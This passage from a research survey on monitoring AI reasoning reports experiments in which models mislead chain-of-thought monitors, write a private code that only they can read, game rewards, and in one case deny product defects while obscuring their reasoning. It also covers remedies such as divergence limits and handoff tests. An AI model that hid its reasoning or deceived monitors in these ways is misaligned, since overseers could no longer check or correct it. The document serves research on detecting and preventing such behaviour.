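Legibility was at least 3.9 in every case, including for the models that were misleading their monitors, so it is of little use for detecting a private meaning. Coverage is more informative but can also miss one. In mathematics, the model that misled the monitor scored nearly as high on coverage as the one that didn't.

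The researchers also considered whether a model could earn the reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. When they told GPT-OSS-120B in a prompt that an evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, 55% of its chains of thought contained the answer at least twice, up from 4%. Deliberate attempts to game the reward stayed at around 1%. Copying is less worrying than a code because the answer still appears in plain words.

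### When the reward favours a private code

The paper's appendix describes an experiment that made a private code the best strategy. A small Qwen model had to solve equations such as 32u + 4 = 3044, and it earned extra reward when a monitor that read its reasoning predicted a wrong answer. Without the mutual-information reward, the model left steps out. The monitor rejected nearly all of this reasoning, but the model's accuracy fell from almost 100% to about 60% because it made mistakes in the steps it did silently.

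Five training runs with the mutual-information reward ended very differently. One model stopped misleading the monitor, wrote out nearly every step and solved almost all the equations. Three still misled it part of the time, for instance by writing mistakes that they didn't carry into their answers. The remaining model wrote text that the monitor couldn't understand. It had by far the highest mutual information, but it had also lost most of its ability to solve the equations.

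That result confirms the worry about "archive", because it shows that a model can score very well with reasoning that only it can use. Anwar and colleagues say that their reward can prevent a model from leaving steps out but does not discourage it from using a code. The experiment was an extreme case, since it rewarded the model for misleading the monitor. Using the code also greatly reduced the model's accuracy, though a larger or better-trained model might lose less.

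The monitor's instructions also seem to have mattered. In the run that produced unreadable text, the researchers had told the monitor to accept incomplete reasoning, so leaving out steps no longer worked. With a larger Qwen model, the same instruction had the opposite effect, and the mutual-information reward restored nearly all of the monitor's accuracy.

The researchers suggest calculating the reward with another model's probabilities, such as the monitor's. A model that read "archive" in its ordinary sense might give deletion a probability of 0.1, and the private use of the word would then score −1.10 instead of 0.98. They haven't tried this, and expect it to make the reward harder to estimate and optimise. It would also tie the training to one reader, and the model being trained might learn that reader's blind spots.

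### Making new meanings expensive

Bakker and Anwar tried a different remedy in October 2026. They kept the model's own probabilities but limited how far training could change what the model does after a given piece of reasoning. Their measure of change is the χ² divergence:

χ² = Σ_y [π(y | x, z) − π_ref(y | x, z)]² / π_ref(y | x, z)

where π_ref is the model before this training. Suppose it deletes the records 10% of the time after writing "archive" and stores them the other 90%. If training raised deletion to 90%, the divergence would be 0.8²/0.1 + 0.8²/0.9, or about 7.1. Two of the experiments used a limit of 0.4, which would let deletion rise only to about 29%.

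The limit therefore makes a new code difficult, but not impossible. The method adjusts the strength of the limit using measurements from groups of samples, so a code that appeared in only one sample in 20 would add about 0.36 to the average and might stay within the limit. A bigger weakness is that the limit helps preserve whatever meanings the model started with, even if the original model already took "archive" to mean "delete". Developers would do better to apply the limit before a model's vocabulary has drifted, or to measure change against an older version.

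Bakker and Anwar used this training, with no reward for doing the task, to repair three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. One model had learned to mislead a monitor on MBPP. Another was a customer-support agent trained on documents, including some about monitoring, as in the experiment by Haskins and colleagues. It had learned from them to deny product defects and obscure its reasoning.

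| Model | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after | Monitor's catch rate before | Monitor's catch rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 86.3% | 26.6% | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Customer-support agent | 55.6% | 24.5% | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Most of the benefit for the coding model came from better behaviour. Its rate of correct solutions rose from 11% to 49%, but the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating. Without the limit on change, the monitor caught 55% of the remaining cheating but also wrongly flagged 20% of the other solutions, compared with 4% with the limit. The customer-support result varied a lot between runs, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the original problem in two other models.

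The third model, GPT-OSS-120B, had learned to reason briefly. On graduate-level science questions, its monitorability score, which combines coverage and legibility, had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The repair recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss. The model's controllability, adjusted for the length of its reasoning, stayed roughly the same, so the training doesn't seem to have made it better at disguising what it writes.

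Undamaged models also benefited, as did probes. After training on one set of harmful requests, a text monitor's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy on safe and unsafe cases) in predicting whether a response would be safe rose from 60.5% to 70.2%, and a probe's rose from 71.4% to 80.2%.

The researchers also tested whether the repaired coding model had given its reasoning new meanings. They gave that reasoning to the pre-repair model and had it write the code. It solved 47.6% of the problems, nearly as many as the repaired model did from its own reasoning (48.2%). The improvement therefore came mainly from changes in the reasoning itself rather than in how the model interpreted it. This doesn't prove that the limit kept the model from developing a code, because a similar exchange without the limit showed no clear change in interpretation either. And because the repaired model came from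 the earlier one, both could share a private meaning from before the repair.

Yan and Hewitt's method ties the reasoning more closely to ordinary language. They have a language model look at samples with high and low rewards and describe in English what the reward seems to favour. They then add this description to the prompt during training. Models trained this way wrote things like "We need to produce buggy solution" in their reasoning. Monitorability improved by 24 or 42 percentage points on average, depending on the measure. But the method works only if the description is right, and it addresses flaws in the reward, not drift in what words mean.

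### Handing the reasoning to another model

An unrelated model is less likely to share a private meaning. In a handoff test, a tester gives part of one model's reasoning to another model and asks it to finish the problem. If the first model uses "archive" to mean "delete" and the second doesn't know the code, the second will continue as though the records were in storage and may get the wrong answer.

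*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* applied this test to 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models. Two much weaker models, with about 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, continued each chain from many different points, and the score was their average accuracy across those points. GPT-OSS-120B solved the problems most accurately itself but came 11th in the handoff test. Kimi-K2-Thinking, whose chains were much longer, came first, though length explained only part of the ranking.

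On mathematics, a weak monitor's flags were more often correct for models with higher handoff scores (a rank correlation of about 0.9). On graduate-level science, no link remained after adjusting for length, probably because the weak monitor lacked the knowledge to check the reasoning. These are correlations across a dozen models, so they don't show that training for easier handoffs would improve monitoring.

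A model can reach the correct answer from another model's reasoning without understanding that reasoning. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, gave several weaker models progressively longer parts of a stronger model's reasoning. On competition mathematics, when the readers had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first correct answers came only after the text contained the answer, so they were mostly copying. When they could continue reasoning, 88% of their first correct answers came before the text contained the answer. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, readers often succeeded because they already knew the answer. A tester should therefore cut off the supplied reasoning before the answer appears, let the reader continue from there, and compare the result with what the reader can do unaided. Roytburg and colleagues found that their ranking changed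 little when they excluded text that already contained the answer.

A weak reader's failure is also ambiguous, because it may struggle with reasoning that is merely compact. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) extracted reasoning from leading models and found that Astra's was the shortest. Strong models could use compact reasoning with almost no loss, but weaker ones got only part of the benefit and sometimes failed to give an answer that the reasoning already stated.

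Comparing readers of different strengths would help distinguish terse reasoning from coded reasoning. If a strong model from another developer can continue the reasoning and a weak one can't, the text is probably just terse. If neither can, the writer may be using private meanings or leaving out too much for anyone to follow. A strong reader might also work out a simple code from context, as it could with the coin letters, but a strong monitor probably could too.

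For agents, the tester could compare actions instead of answers. If the original agent writes "archive" and then deletes the records, but several unrelated models put them into storage after reading the same reasoning, the difference would reveal the private meaning without anyone decoding it. Those models would need the same glossary and other context as the agent, since otherwise the test would also flag an honest agent following its company's definitions.
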